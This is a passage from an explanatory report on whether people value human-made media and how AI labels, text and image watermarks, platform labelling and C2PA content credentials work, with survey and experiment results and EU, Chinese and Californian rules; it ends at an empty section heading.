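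If the Replicant Effect holds more widely, people may object less to AI once almost everything is AI-made. How quickly their objections would fade depends on what drives the effect, as two invented rules illustrate. Suppose people penalise AI according to how well an item's source distinguishes it from other items, measured as the AI share multiplied by the human share. The penalty is largest when half of all items are AI-made. At an AI share of 90% it is 36% of that maximum, and at 99% it is 4%. Suppose instead that people penalise AI whenever a human alternative exists. The penalty then stays at full strength until the last human item disappears, and a scarce human profile might stand out more than ever.

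Jakesch and colleagues tested a mixture of AI-written and human-written profiles and a set written only by AI, but nothing in between, so their results fit both rules. They measured trust ratings, not whether anyone would refuse to rent. Their first experiment also showed each participant only one kind of profile, and as the experiments with art showed, people often express a preference only when they can compare.

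The first and second experiments recruited the same kind of participants in the same way, but differed in what participants believed about the mix of profiles. A shrinking penalty in a world full of AI would therefore not prove that people had stopped valuing human work. They might still prefer it and show that preference again as soon as they had a choice.

### Signs of change since the first chatbots

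The AI disclosure penalty is older than ChatGPT. Dibia cites an earlier study in which readers preferred news articles when told that a person had written them, even though readers who did not know the source had rated the computer-written versions more credible. Horton, White and Iyengar found that people valued art less when it had an AI label in their first two experiments in 2017 and 2018, and again in their last in 2023, after good image generators had arrived.

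Comparing the early and late experiments gives only weak evidence about whether the penalty is growing or shrinking, because they used different questions and designs, and either could explain a difference in its size. The 16 experiments by Raj, Berg and Seamans described earlier also ended in June 2024, before the release of many of the models whose output now fools people. Surveys that repeat their questions, such as the Reuters Institute's, measure how worried people are about fakes, but that worry can change without changing how much people would give up to get something authentic.

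One study has followed the same people for five years, but all of them are professional or hobbyist painters. *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (Meng, Chen et al., 2025) recruited 17 Chinese digital painters in 2021 and gave them a questionnaire and an interview every year until 2025. The painters resisted generative AI at first. Many then adopted it, often reluctantly and because their peers had, and later reconsidered what their own work was for. Their concerns about copyright, authorship and the security of creative jobs grew as they got used to the tools.

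So people can use AI more and more and still care who made something, at least when their income or identity depends on it. Audiences have less at stake. The study is also small, and four painters, three of them professionals, dropped out before the end. All the painters lived through the same five years, so the study can't show what they would have thought if AI tools had stayed crude.

Amazon reviews could eventually show a trend among readers. Dibia collected the reviews described earlier between 28 February and 7 March 2026 and plans to release the scoring method so that others can repeat the count. Excluding books about generative AI, 25 of 826 critical reviews, or about 3%, voiced a clear suspicion that AI had written the book. A much higher share in 2028 could mean that readers cared more, that more of the books were AI-written, or that "AI-generated" had become a more common insult.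 A repeat study would therefore also need to record how harshly reviewers treated books they suspected.

### A panel study that could settle it

Researchers could answer the question with a panel study, in which they question the same people repeatedly, if they also controlled how much synthetic media those people saw. They could pay a random half of the participants to watch a feed of AI-generated video for, say, half an hour a day for two years, and pay the rest to watch clips filmed by people for the same time. Neither group could avoid AI content elsewhere, so the study would compare heavy exposure with ordinary exposure.

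Every six months, participants would bid real money on human-made and AI-made items. They could bid the way Abel and Johnson's readers did. The researchers would guarantee each item's origin, so a change in the gap between the two bids could not come from a loss of trust. The items would have to include news photographs as well as stories and pictures, because we have learned little about news from the payment experiments so far. Participants would also bid to find out reliably whether an item of unknown origin was human-made or AI-made, which would measure how much they want to know.

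AI work will improve during the study, and that alone might shrink the gap in bids. To account for this, a separate group would rate every item without knowing its origin. The study should also reuse some items in every wave, each time with people who haven't seen them.

The study would have to be large. Suppose heavy exposure changed the gap in bids by 0.1 standard deviations, roughly a third of the drop in ratings that Abel and Johnson found. If each participant bid on one item, researchers would need about 12,500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. They would need about 3,100 if everyone bid on both a human and an AI item and the two bids were moderately correlated. The second design is cheaper and lets participants compare the items, but it makes the purpose of the study obvious, and repeated questions about AI may make people care about it more.

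If heavy exposure erodes the demand for authenticity, the gap in bids should narrow in the heavily exposed group, even for items whose origin is certain. If exposure makes authenticity more valuable, the gap should widen. If it only makes people distrustful, the gap should stay the same, but they should call more genuine items fake in separate tests. Researchers should then return the heavily exposed group to an ordinary feed and ask for bids again a few months later. If the gap narrowed and then recovered, the participants would have adapted temporarily without losing their preference for authentic items.

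## What this means for AI labels and watermarks

Nobody has yet run a panel study like that, but lawmakers have already acted. China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, and since 2 December 2026 the EU has required AI companies to mark the output of their older systems as well as their new ones. These rules depend partly on the demand for authenticity, because a label saying that AI made a picture is of little use to viewers who don't mind. Labels can also fail before they reach anyone who might care.

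### Six steps from the generator to the viewer

A label influences a viewer only if six things happen. The AI tool has to mark the item, and the mark has to survive editing, copying and uploading. The platform has to read the mark. The viewer has to see the label, understand it and care about it. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, labels would influence viewers for only 26% of AI items, and making any one step perfect would raise that to 33%.

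Some marks are metadata, which is information stored in a file alongside the picture, such as a field saying that AI generated it. Software can read metadata easily, but a screenshot doesn't copy it, and platforms can strip it when people upload files. The *Washington Post* tested this with an AI video that carried content credentials, the signed records described in the next section. None of the platforms it tested kept the data or let users see it, according to a copy of the article in the AI Incident Database. Only YouTube gave any sign that the video was not real, in a description that viewers had to click to open.

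A watermark is harder to strip because it is part of the content. Software can watermark an image by changing many pixels by amounts too small to see, in a pattern that a matching detector can pick up.

### How a watermark hides in text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it usually has several reasonable choices. One common kind of watermark uses a secret key and the preceding words to split the vocabulary into two random-looking halves, with a new split for each token. The software nudges the model slightly towards one half, and the text still reads as ordinary prose. Someone with the key can recreate every split and count how many tokens came from the favoured half.

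In unmarked text, about 50% of tokens should come from the half of the vocabulary that the watermark favours. Suppose the watermark raises that to 65%. A marked passage of 200 tokens would then contain about 130 favoured tokens, and fewer than one unmarked passage in 50,000 would contain at least that many by chance. A marked remark of 20 tokens would contain about 13, but 13% of unmarked remarks would contain at least that many. A watermark therefore gives a probability, which is useful only when the text is fairly long.

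*The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its text watermark as a way to determine how likely it is that Claude helped write something. The watermark adds no hidden characters and carries nothing that identifies the user. Some critics object that influencing a model's word choices must make its writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on marking, replies that quality suffers only in texts shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. Many social media posts and comments are shorter than that.

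Rewriting weakens the signal. If someone replaced half the words in the 200-token passage, the expected number of favoured tokens would fall from 130 to 115. About 2% of unmarked passages would reach 115 by chance, so a teacher who accused students on that basis would wrongly accuse about one honest student in 50. Translating the text, or having an unmarked model paraphrase it, can remove nearly all of the signal. Heavy cropping and compression can damage an image's watermark. People who run a model on their own computer can often turn off the marking.

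A watermark also helps only people who have a working detector. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, looked for detectors from 13 companies. It found six and fooled five of them.

### Platforms miss most of the marks

Indicator has also tested whether platforms label AI content. For its first audit, published in October 2025, it posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate for images, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own AI tool, while Google and Meta regularly failed to label content made with their own tools.

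The second audit, in March 2026, used more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Indicator reported that Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%, and was the only platform that had not improved since October.

Much of the problem is that AI tools and platforms use different formats. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, explains that Meta's tool records AI use in an ordinary metadata field, while OpenAI and Google record it in content credentials, using different versions of the standard. LinkedIn reads content credentials but not the ordinary field, so it recognised everything from OpenAI and Google and nothing from Meta. Pinterest reads both but couldn't interpret Google's version. Each platform therefore recognised two of the three companies' marks, which is why both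 scored 67%. IPTC recommends that AI tools write the information in both places.

These audits probably overstate how well platforms would catch a deliberate forger, because Indicator used tools from companies that support marking, and a forger can choose a tool that leaves no mark. On the other hand, creators sometimes label their own posts, which an audit of automatic labelling can miss. AI Forensics examined search results in 2025 and found labels on about half of the AI imagery on TikTok and on three of only 13 AI posts on Instagram. Both Indicator audits took place before the EU's marking duties began, and platforms may have improved since.

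### Few people recall seeing labels

Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries in June and July 2025. Although 77% said they used news every day, only 19% said they saw AI labels on news daily, and 28% said weekly. Felix Simon, a researcher at the institute, asked of publishers' labels in *How people are using generative AI, and what this means for news*, "if no one sees them, what effect will that have?"

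The survey can't show whether people overlooked labels or the labels were never there. Besides pictures, publishers use AI for translation and spelling, and many would not label such uses. Only about 15% of respondents said they often or always suspected that a news outlet had used AI without saying so.

Experiments can separate the two, because the researchers know the label was present. In the experiment by Adena and colleagues, labels did little to correct readers' mistaken beliefs about where a picture came from. Platforms often use less prominent notices than a line of text directly under the picture, and their users scroll past much faster.

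### What viewers think a label means

People who notice a label can still misread it. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reviews earlier research in which people were more likely to take "deepfake" or "manipulated" than "AI-generated" as a sign of deliberate deception. It also notes that trust in a label varied with its design.

Wording matters for text too, as Altay and Gilardi found.

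In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the US and UK. In the first, in 2023, each participant saw 16 headlines, half true and half false. People wrote some versions of the headlines and ChatGPT wrote the others. An AI label lowered ratings for accuracy and willingness to share by 2.66 percentage points, regardless of whether the headline was true or who wrote it. A "False" label lowered them by 9.33 points.

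The second experiment showed why. Some participants read that AI had only polished the text, some that it had written a first draft, some that it had chosen the topic and written the whole article, and some read no explanation. The label reduced belief only in the last two groups. Without guidance, people seem to assume that "AI-generated" means no human was involved. A newspaper that labels an article because AI translated it may therefore lose credibility with readers who think AI wrote it.

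### What labels do when people see them

Labels reduce belief in pictures more reliably. Wittenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed people social media posts with AI-generated images. Labels lowered belief in what the posts implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations in two experiments, and willingness to share by 0.15 and 0.11. Someone who didn't care whether an image was real might believe it less but share it just as readily, so the drop in sharing suggests that some people do care. That drop was smaller than the drop in belief, though, and people only said whether they would share the posts.

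Evidence on text is more mixed. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a random sample of UK adults, which represents the public better than the volunteer panels in most such studies. The label made people rate an article as less accurate but had limited broader effects. In a Chinese experiment with 433 people, labels lowered trust in true science posts and raised it in false ones (ScienceBlog, *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts*). The second result conflicts with Altay and Gilardi's finding that labels lowered belief in both, and it would be a serious problem if replicated.

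AI labels may not make arguments less persuasive. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as importing medicines or paying college athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. The messages moved support by an average of 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

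Messages labeled as AI-generated moved support 0.11 points more than unlabeled messages, a difference well within chance. The data rule out the label having reduced the persuasive effect by more than about 1.7 points, which is less than a fifth of that effect. Participants had noticed the labels, since 92% of those who saw an AI or human label believed it. Labels also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was.

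The difference between pictures and arguments makes sense because a picture's value as evidence depends on how it was made. One image in a German experiment showed the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. It is evidence that he did so only if a camera took it. An argument for importing medicines is equally strong whoever wrote it, provided its facts are right, and Gallegos and colleagues had corrected the factual errors. Their label also called the AI an expert, and they chose topics on which few people had firm opinions. A plainer label might have more effect on a heated topic or on a message that appealed to the writer's own experience.

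Raj, Berg and Seamans (2026) found that readers rate stories and poems lower when they carry an AI label. In such writing, the author is part of what readers value. Labels thus seem to matter most where people want a true record or a human author, and least where they only want a good argument.

### What a missing label tells viewers

If some AI items carry labels, people may conclude that unlabelled items are genuine, which is called the implied authenticity effect. The name comes from the implied truth effect, in which fact-checkers' warnings on some false headlines make the unmarked ones seem more credible. That effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants, according to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*.

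Some reassurance is justified. Let *a* be the share of items that AI made and *k* the share of those that carry a label. If no genuine item carries a label by mistake, the chance that an unlabelled item is AI-made is

*a* × (1 − *k*) ÷ (1 − *a* × *k*).

Suppose 300 of every 1,000 items are AI-made:

| Share of AI items with a label | AI items without a label | Chance that an unlabelled item is AI |
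|---|---|---|
| 0% | 300 | 30% |
| 14% (Instagram, March 2026) | 258 | 27% |
| 30% | 210 | 23% |
| 67% (LinkedIn and Pinterest, March 2026) | 99 | 12% |
| 90% | 30 | 4% |

When labels cover 30% of synthetic items, people who take a missing label to mean "real" will be wrong about nearly one unlabelled item in four. At 90% coverage, they will be wrong about one in 25. With no labels at all, an unlabelled item is more likely to be synthetic than at either level, but people have no reason to find a missing label reassuring. Missing labels therefore mislead people most when labels are common enough to notice but too rare to rely on.

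*Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) tested this on 877 German Instagram users in April 2025. Each participant saw 12 posts, six with real news photographs and six with AI-generated or AI-altered images, and judged whether the events had happened. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI images were labeled, as "AI-generated" in one group and "Misleading" in the other.

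The labels lowered belief in the labelled images by about 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100 (0.27 standard deviations), and the two wordings worked equally well. Belief in unlabelled images rose by 1.9 points (0.057 standard deviations), about a fifth of the size of the direct effect. The rise was clearer for real photographs (2.4 points) than for unlabelled AI images (1.1 points, not statistically significant).

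If anything, the absence of a label reassured participants too little. Half of all the images were AI-generated, but only three of the nine unlabelled ones were, so someone who knew this should have become 17 points more confident that an unlabelled image was real. Participants became only 1.9 points more confident. However, they didn't know these proportions, and they were mostly young and well educated, with an average age of 31.

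These figures also suggest roughly when partial labelling does more good than harm. If a label lowers belief in an AI image by 9.1 points and raises belief in an unlabelled one by 1.1, labels lower average belief in AI images once they cover more than about 11% of them. If the increase is 1.9 points, the threshold is 17%. Instagram's 14% lies between the two. The calculation assumes that belief in unlabelled images rises by the same amount at any coverage, which nobody has tested.

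The most harmful AI items are the least likely to carry labels, which averages obscure. Suppose ten of the 300 AI items are deliberate forgeries without marks, and platforms label 90% of the rest. That leaves 39 AI items without a label, and the ten forgeries make up about a quarter of them, up from 3% before labelling. The labelled items are mostly harmless, and a viewer who relies on labels will be less suspicious of the forgeries.

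In the earlier research on fact-checking, adding a "Verified" label to true headlines removed the implied truth effect. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest testing a similar label, such as "Human-made", for images.

### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act places duties on providers, which supply AI systems, and on deployers, which use them. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 according to IAPP, postponed one of these duties for older systems.

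| Duty | Who it applies to | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in machine-readable form | Providers of systems that reached the market on or after 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| The same | Providers of systems already on the market by then | 2 December 2026 |
| Label deepfakes, and AI text on matters of public interest that no human has reviewed | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |
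| Tell people that they are interacting with AI | Providers of chatbots and similar systems | 2 August 2026 |

The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) sets out the two dates for marking. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, confirms that the delay does not cover the other duties. Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that providers who fail to mark their output risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

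Systems that only help with routine editing, without substantially changing the material, are exempt. So are systems that the law authorises for detecting or preventing crime, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, 2026). It also reports that common technical standards for marking, and rules to make different detectors work together, were still being prepared when the December deadline passed. The lack of common standards matters because incompatible formats caused much of the failure in Indicator's second audit.

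To help companies comply, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on 10 June 2026. One part describes how providers can make their output detectable, and the other describes how deployers can label it (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Once the Commission and the AI Board approve the code as adequate, companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply.

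The EU's exemption for text that a person has reviewed fits Altay and Gilardi's results better than a blanket labeling rule would. Readers take "AI-generated" to mean that no human was involved, and this will usually be true of the text that the EU requires to be labeled. But a careless review may be enough to avoid the label.

China's rules, as Pawelczyk and colleagues describe them, cover text, audio, video and images and require both a visible label and a mark in the metadata. They also penalise people who remove labels or who pass off human-made content as AI-generated. The EU's rules focus on marking content when it is generated and on deployers' own labels, and do little to make social networks read and display marks added by other companies' generators. Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, whom Uuk cites, says providers will need to work with platforms to make the marks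 visible. IPTC expects legislation in California and elsewhere to force platforms to display them.

### Marks that work without the viewer

A visible label only works if viewers care about it, but a platform can use machine-readable marks to recommend AI videos less often or refuse to pay for them. Several platforms have begun to restrict AI content, although they rely partly on their own detection software and users' reports. According to Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content*, LinkedIn introduced a button for reporting "AI slop" in July 2026 and reduces the reach of such posts. Snapchat stopped recommending wholly AI-generated videos on its Spotlight feed in August. In January, YouTube closed 16 channels with a combined 35 million subscribers under its policy on inauthentic content.

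Platforms have commercial reasons for this. MIDiA Research's *Seems like AI slop* argues that a social platform loses its value if users stop talking to each other and just consume AI content. Users' preferences still matter, but the platform may be responding more to their boredom with repetitive videos, or their wish to hear from friends, than to a concern for true records. A platform acting on these motives might remove dull clips and leave up an exciting forgery.

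Platforms also have a reason not to show labels. Copenhagen Business School reports research in which AI labels reduced engagement on social media, and platforms earn money from engagement. If viewers care about authenticity, a platform that labels thoroughly may lose some of their attention to one that doesn't. A legal duty to label is therefore most useful where demand for authenticity is strong. Where viewers are indifferent, labels don't reduce engagement, but they also achieve little.

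TikTok, Meta and Google require advertisers to disclose AI use in their ads, according to Compare the Cloud's *Seven platforms, one rule*. The requirement gives advertisers a reason to avoid AI, or to use it carefully, only if they expect complaints like those McDonald's received over its Christmas ad. Even without complaints, platforms could use the disclosures to reject ads that misrepresent a product, which would protect customers whether or not they read the labels.

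Gallegos and colleagues' result is another reason not to rely on viewers alone. A summary from Stanford HAI suggests media literacy lessons and reducing the reach of AI content as alternatives. Reach matters most for influence campaigns, where the harm may come more from the number of messages than from people being wrong about who wrote them.

Fact-checkers can also use watermarks that the public never sees. A watermark could have exposed the fake recording of General al-Burhan within minutes if the tool that made it had added one. But the absence of a watermark could not have proved that the recording of Mubarak Ardol was genuine, because Ardol could have claimed that the forger used a tool that doesn't add them.

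## Credentials that vouch for genuine content

Proving that a recording is genuine requires evidence attached to it, such as a signed note of which device made it and when. Camera makers, software companies and news organisations have spent several years building a system for these notes. Quinn (2025), in *C2PA and Media Provenance updates*, summed up the reasoning for news publishers: "Proving what's real is easier than detecting what's fake". Honest photographers have a reason to keep a mark that supports them, but forgers avoid any that would give them away.

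Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, made the same argument at the end of 2025. He thought it would be more practical to fingerprint real media than fake media, and suggested that cameras sign pictures as they take them. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) expect synthetic media eventually to eclipse authentic media and call for prioritizing "certifying reality itself".

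### From the shutter to the reader

The main system is an open standard called C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which drew on projects by Adobe and by the BBC and Microsoft. A content credential is a signed record, or manifest, attached to the file. For example, when a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street, a camera that supports the standard can attach a credential to the image.

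1. The camera computes a hash of the picture, a short string of characters that would almost certainly come out differently if anything in the picture changed. It puts the hash in a manifest with details such as the date and the camera model, and signs the manifest with a secret key.
2. The photographer straightens and brightens the picture in Photoshop. The software keeps the camera's record, adds a list of the edits and a hash of the new version, and signs the result with its own key.
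3. The newspaper adds its own signature when it publishes the picture. The news standards body IPTC runs a list of verified publishers, which IPTC's *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials* covers, so that software can recognise whose signature it is.
4. A reader's browser or app recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. It checks each signature with the signer's public key, which can confirm a signature but can't create one. It also looks up whether the signer's certificate comes from an authority on the official trust list, which any organisation can join if it meets the coalition's requirements, according to C2PA (2025).

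If someone later paints out a stranded car with software that ignores the standard, the hash no longer matches and the check fails. A screenshot has no manifest. Credentials are therefore "evidence of provenance when present and silent when absent", as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* puts it. A watermark can partly make up for this. It holds less information than a manifest, but it can survive a screenshot and lead software to a stored copy of the full record.

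Apple (2026) announced a separate system, Apple Reference Image, with the iPhone 18 Pro in September. Gregory (2026) explains how it works in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* The owner switches the camera to a special mode, in which the sensor signs the raw data before any software processes it, along with the earliest time the picture could have been taken. A second timestamp soon afterwards sets the latest possible time. If the owner later wants proof, Apple's servers check the signatures, turn the raw data into a viewable image and sign it. The owner can edit the ordinary photo freely, and viewers can compare it with the reference image, as people once compared a print with its negative.

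Timestamps like these could have settled the dispute over the date of Senator McConnell's photograph. But viewers have to trust Apple for every reference image, whereas C2PA accepts signatures from many companies.

### What a valid signature does not prove

A valid signature means that nobody has changed the record since the signer made it. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that a signature can't reveal events that nobody recorded or establish that the scene is true. The film-makers who staged naval battles with toy boats could have signed their footage with valid credentials. A genuine picture with a false caption would also pass every check.

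Even an accurate list of edits can mislead. *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023) describes a photograph of the French football team after the 2018 World Cup that led to accusations of racial discrimination because the Black players seemed to be standing in the second row. Someone had cropped the picture, and the original showed Black players in the front row. A credential would have recorded the crop as one routine edit.

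A forger can also display an AI image on a screen and photograph it. The signature is valid because the camera did capture what was in front of it. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* (2026) addresses this by checking that the subject was three-dimensional. Developers raised the same problem with Apple's design, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper does not specify whether its fraud checks look for photographed screens.

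Some devices are also easier to hack than others. Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline camera can't give high-confidence results unless its hardware includes a secure enclave, a protected area that keeps the signing process out of an attacker's reach. They also warn of "reversal" attacks, which make genuine content look synthetic. For example, someone might make a trivial AI edit to a real photograph of police violence so that platforms mark the whole picture as AI-edited. They recommend showing viewers which parts of a picture were edited.

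### What a missing credential means

Suppose again that 300 of every 1,000 images are AI-made, and that none of these has a credential presenting it as a camera photograph. If *g* is the share of images that are genuine and *q* the share of genuine images with a credential, the chance that an image without one is genuine is

*g* × (1 − *q*) ÷ (1 − *g* × *q*).

| Genuine images with a credential | Genuine images without one | Chance that an image without one is genuine |
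|---|---|---|
| 0% | 700 | 70% |
| 5% | 665 | 69% |
| 50% | 350 | 54% |
| 90% | 70 | 19% |
| 99% | 7 | 2% |

When 5% of genuine images carry a credential, a missing one is almost no evidence that an image is fake, but at 90% it is strong evidence. An image without a credential becomes more likely to be fake than genuine only once about 57% of genuine images have one.

The presence of a credential becomes informative at much lower adoption than its absence does, though it is less reliable while credentials are rare. Suppose forgers get valid camera credentials onto 1% of AI images, or three of the 300, by photographing screens or hacking cameras. At 5% adoption, 35 genuine images have credentials, so about 8% of the images with credentials are fake. At 90% adoption, 630 genuine images have them, and the same three fakes make up only 0.5% of the images with credentials.

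### Adoption in late 2026

Credential coverage is probably still much closer to 5% than to 90%. Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first consumer camera to ship with credentials. Young and colleagues list later models from Nikon and Canon, as well as Google's Pixel 10 phone. As of April 2026, support was concentrated in expensive cameras, according to Fstoppers' *What Is Truth in a Post-Photography World?* (2026). Apple's feature requires a phone that costs at least $1,199, and owners must turn it on. At launch it was unavailable in China, and buyers in the EU could view reference images but not take them. Sony's system covers still images but not video.

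Platforms are the weakest part of the credential system. Fstoppers found that in April, viewers of images on Instagram or X saw no verifiable provenance, even if the photographer had signed the image in the camera. Mosseri had already spent several months calling for cameras that sign their images. TikTok joined the coalition's steering committee in July, according to C2PA (2026). In newsrooms, the BBC and the Canadian broadcaster CBC have obtained publisher certificates, Deutsche Welle has tried labels on its pages, and France Télévisions has built credentials into its production.

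The share of genuine pictures that reach viewers with a credential is the product of several shares. If 60% came from devices that could sign, owners had switched signing on for 20% of those, and half the signed files kept their credentials through uploading, only 6% would reach viewers with one. Selling more phones that can sign raises only the first share.

California has legislated on all three. According to Young and colleagues, the state's AI Transparency Act requires large platforms, from January 2027, to detect standard provenance data, keep it where technically feasible, and let users inspect it. Devices produced for sale in California from 2028 must let their owners add provenance data to what they record. But owners can choose not to, and older phones will remain in use for years. Young and colleagues worry that the platform requirement covers any data in a widely adopted format,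 including ordinary metadata that anyone can edit, so users might see forged details presented in the same way as signed ones.

### The start-up problem

Photographers gain little by signing pictures if platforms discard the signatures. While few pictures are signed, platforms also gain little by displaying signatures, and viewers rarely see them and don't learn to look for them. In PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025), reporters who had tested the system for two weeks called it mostly useless because companies had introduced it so inconsistently. Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones, for instance, added credentials only to photos with AI edits. A credential on a Leica photo showed that a camera had taken it, while one on a Samsung photo showed that AI had changed it.

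The payment model from the first section shows why adoption is hardest at the start. At 5% adoption, a buyer who values genuineness at $20 and trusts credentials completely thinks an unsigned picture is 69% likely to be genuine, so a credential is worth about $6. At 90% adoption, it is worth about $16. Early adopters bear the same costs as later ones for much less benefit. This is a common reason for governments to require a technology, as California has done.

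Some photographers apparently already find proof worth paying for. Stout reports in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* that Sony has opened its verification service to individual photographers who buy a licence. The service lets people share proof that a camera took a picture. News organisations already had their own version. The number of individuals who sign up would be useful evidence about the demand for authenticity, at least among people who sell pictures.

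### Who loses when unsigned means suspect

The credential is worth more at high adoption because buyers will pay less for pictures without one. At 5% adoption, the same buyer would pay about $14 more for an unsigned picture than for a known fake. At 90% adoption, the buyer would pay only about $4 more, even though the photographer has done nothing differently.

The loss would fall most heavily on people with old or cheap devices. Suppose 90% of genuine pictures worldwide have credentials, but none from one region do because people there can't afford the right phones. If the region produces the usual share of fakes, a picture from there is 70% likely to be genuine. A viewer who applies the worldwide figure for pictures without credentials would put the chance at 19% and reject most of the region's genuine pictures.

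A witness filming soldiers may own a suitable phone but fear that the record will identify them. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* examines what the standard means for privacy and identity, since any system that supports it can read and exchange the data. Gregory, who has worked for years on trusted capture tools at the human rights group WITNESS, praises Apple for not tying trust to identity. Apple's system does not rely on location data, and its final signature is the same on every user's pictures.

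Gregory and colleagues began building their own tools about 15 years ago because people kept claiming that real footage from places such as Syria was false. Credentials could help the witnesses whom people are quickest to disbelieve, but only those who have the right device and dare to use it. To protect the rest, news organisations and platforms would have to draw no conclusion from a missing credential, even once footage without one is statistically more likely to be fake.

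### Do people notice credentials?

Few people open credentials when they see them. In *Evaluating Image Trust Labels in a News Recommender System*, Forstner, Lysova and colleagues had 202 people in the UK and US choose articles on a mock news site. One group saw ordinary credential labels under some pictures, two groups saw a letter grade for the quality of the picture's provenance, and a fourth saw no labels. Only one to three people in each labelled group of about 50 (2% to 6%) clicked for an explanation.

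The experiment also included a small test of demand, in which two of the four articles recommended in each round had a label. The labels did not significantly affect which articles people picked or raise their trust in the pictures, but with groups this small, a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. Labels did raise trust in the articles, and 44% of the people who saw them thought the labels rated how trustworthy the article was. A false story could therefore gain credibility from a properly signed photograph.

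Trattner, Forstner and colleagues found clearer benefits in a much larger experiment, reported in *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*. They showed article previews to 6,114 people in the US, UK and Norway in late 2024. Some previews had no credential, and others had a small logo, a short summary or a full panel with the picture's history. Credentials made people rate the images as more credible and trust the news source more.

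But the study left out AI-generated images, so it can't show whether credentials help people tell genuine pictures from fakes. The researchers also had to write some of the credential details themselves, and used placeholder text for the edits. Participants couldn't check any of the information, so they were responding to an official-looking panel that a forger could also make.

### Broken credentials and honest pictures

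Feng and colleagues did include deceptive items. They showed 595 people in the US and UK a mock Twitter feed and asked how much they agreed with the claim that went with each picture or video. Participants then saw the same feed with credentials. About half saw only intact ones, and the rest saw a mixture of intact, incomplete and invalid ones. The table gives the average change in agreement, which participants rated from 1 to 5.

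| Credential | Items with true claims | Items with false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Intact, in a feed where all were intact | +0.02 (not significant) | −0.35 |
| Intact, in a mixed feed | +0.20 | −0.25 |
| Incomplete | −0.45 | −0.86 |
| Invalid | −1.24 | −0.57 |

Credentials helped most when they revealed that someone had combined several pictures into one. Agreement with the false claims attached to two such composites fell by 0.82 and 0.92 points. Intact credentials made little difference for true items unless broken ones appeared nearby for comparison.

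The damage to honest items is more worrying. The rows of the table involve different posts, but Feng and colleagues also compared the same posts between feeds. People who saw an honest news picture with an "invalid" credential agreed with its true claim 1.16 points less than people who saw it with an intact one. For another honest picture, an "incomplete" credential lowered agreement by 0.43 points. A credential can be incomplete for innocent reasons, such as an editor using old software. Participants took a fault in the record as a fault in the picture, and some asked for red and green colours, which would reinforce that mistake.

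The study had no group that rated the feed twice without credentials, so some of the change may come from being asked again. Participants had also seen a pictorial guide to the credentials beforehand, and a couple said they would not have noticed the icon without it. On a real feed, both the benefits and the harm would probably be smaller.

### Certifying that a person made it

Credentials mainly concern whether an item is a true record. Readers and art buyers who want human-made work need to know whether a human made it, which no sensor can detect. The Authors Guild, a US writers' organisation, introduced a "Human Authored" mark for books in 2025, but it relies on the author's own declaration. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) argues for making such checks part of how labour markets work.

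Buyers can't check authorship even after reading the book, which makes cheating tempting. Suppose the mark adds $2 to the price of each of 1,000 copies. If a false claim has a 5% chance of being discovered, the penalty would have to exceed $40,000 to make cheating unprofitable on average. A declaration alone is unlikely to carry a penalty that large.

Records of how a work was made would be stronger evidence. Ian Padgham, who edited Le Creuset's video by hand, could in principle have published the original footage with a signed history of every edit. Such records are weaker evidence for writing, because someone can retype an AI draft and save it in stages. C2PA's secure metadata also works for only a few kinds of text file, such as PDFs and Office documents. Certifiers would still have to decide what counts as human-made, and many works now combine human and AI contributions, like the computer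 games that people designed by instructing an AI agent.

### How credentials fare under the three views

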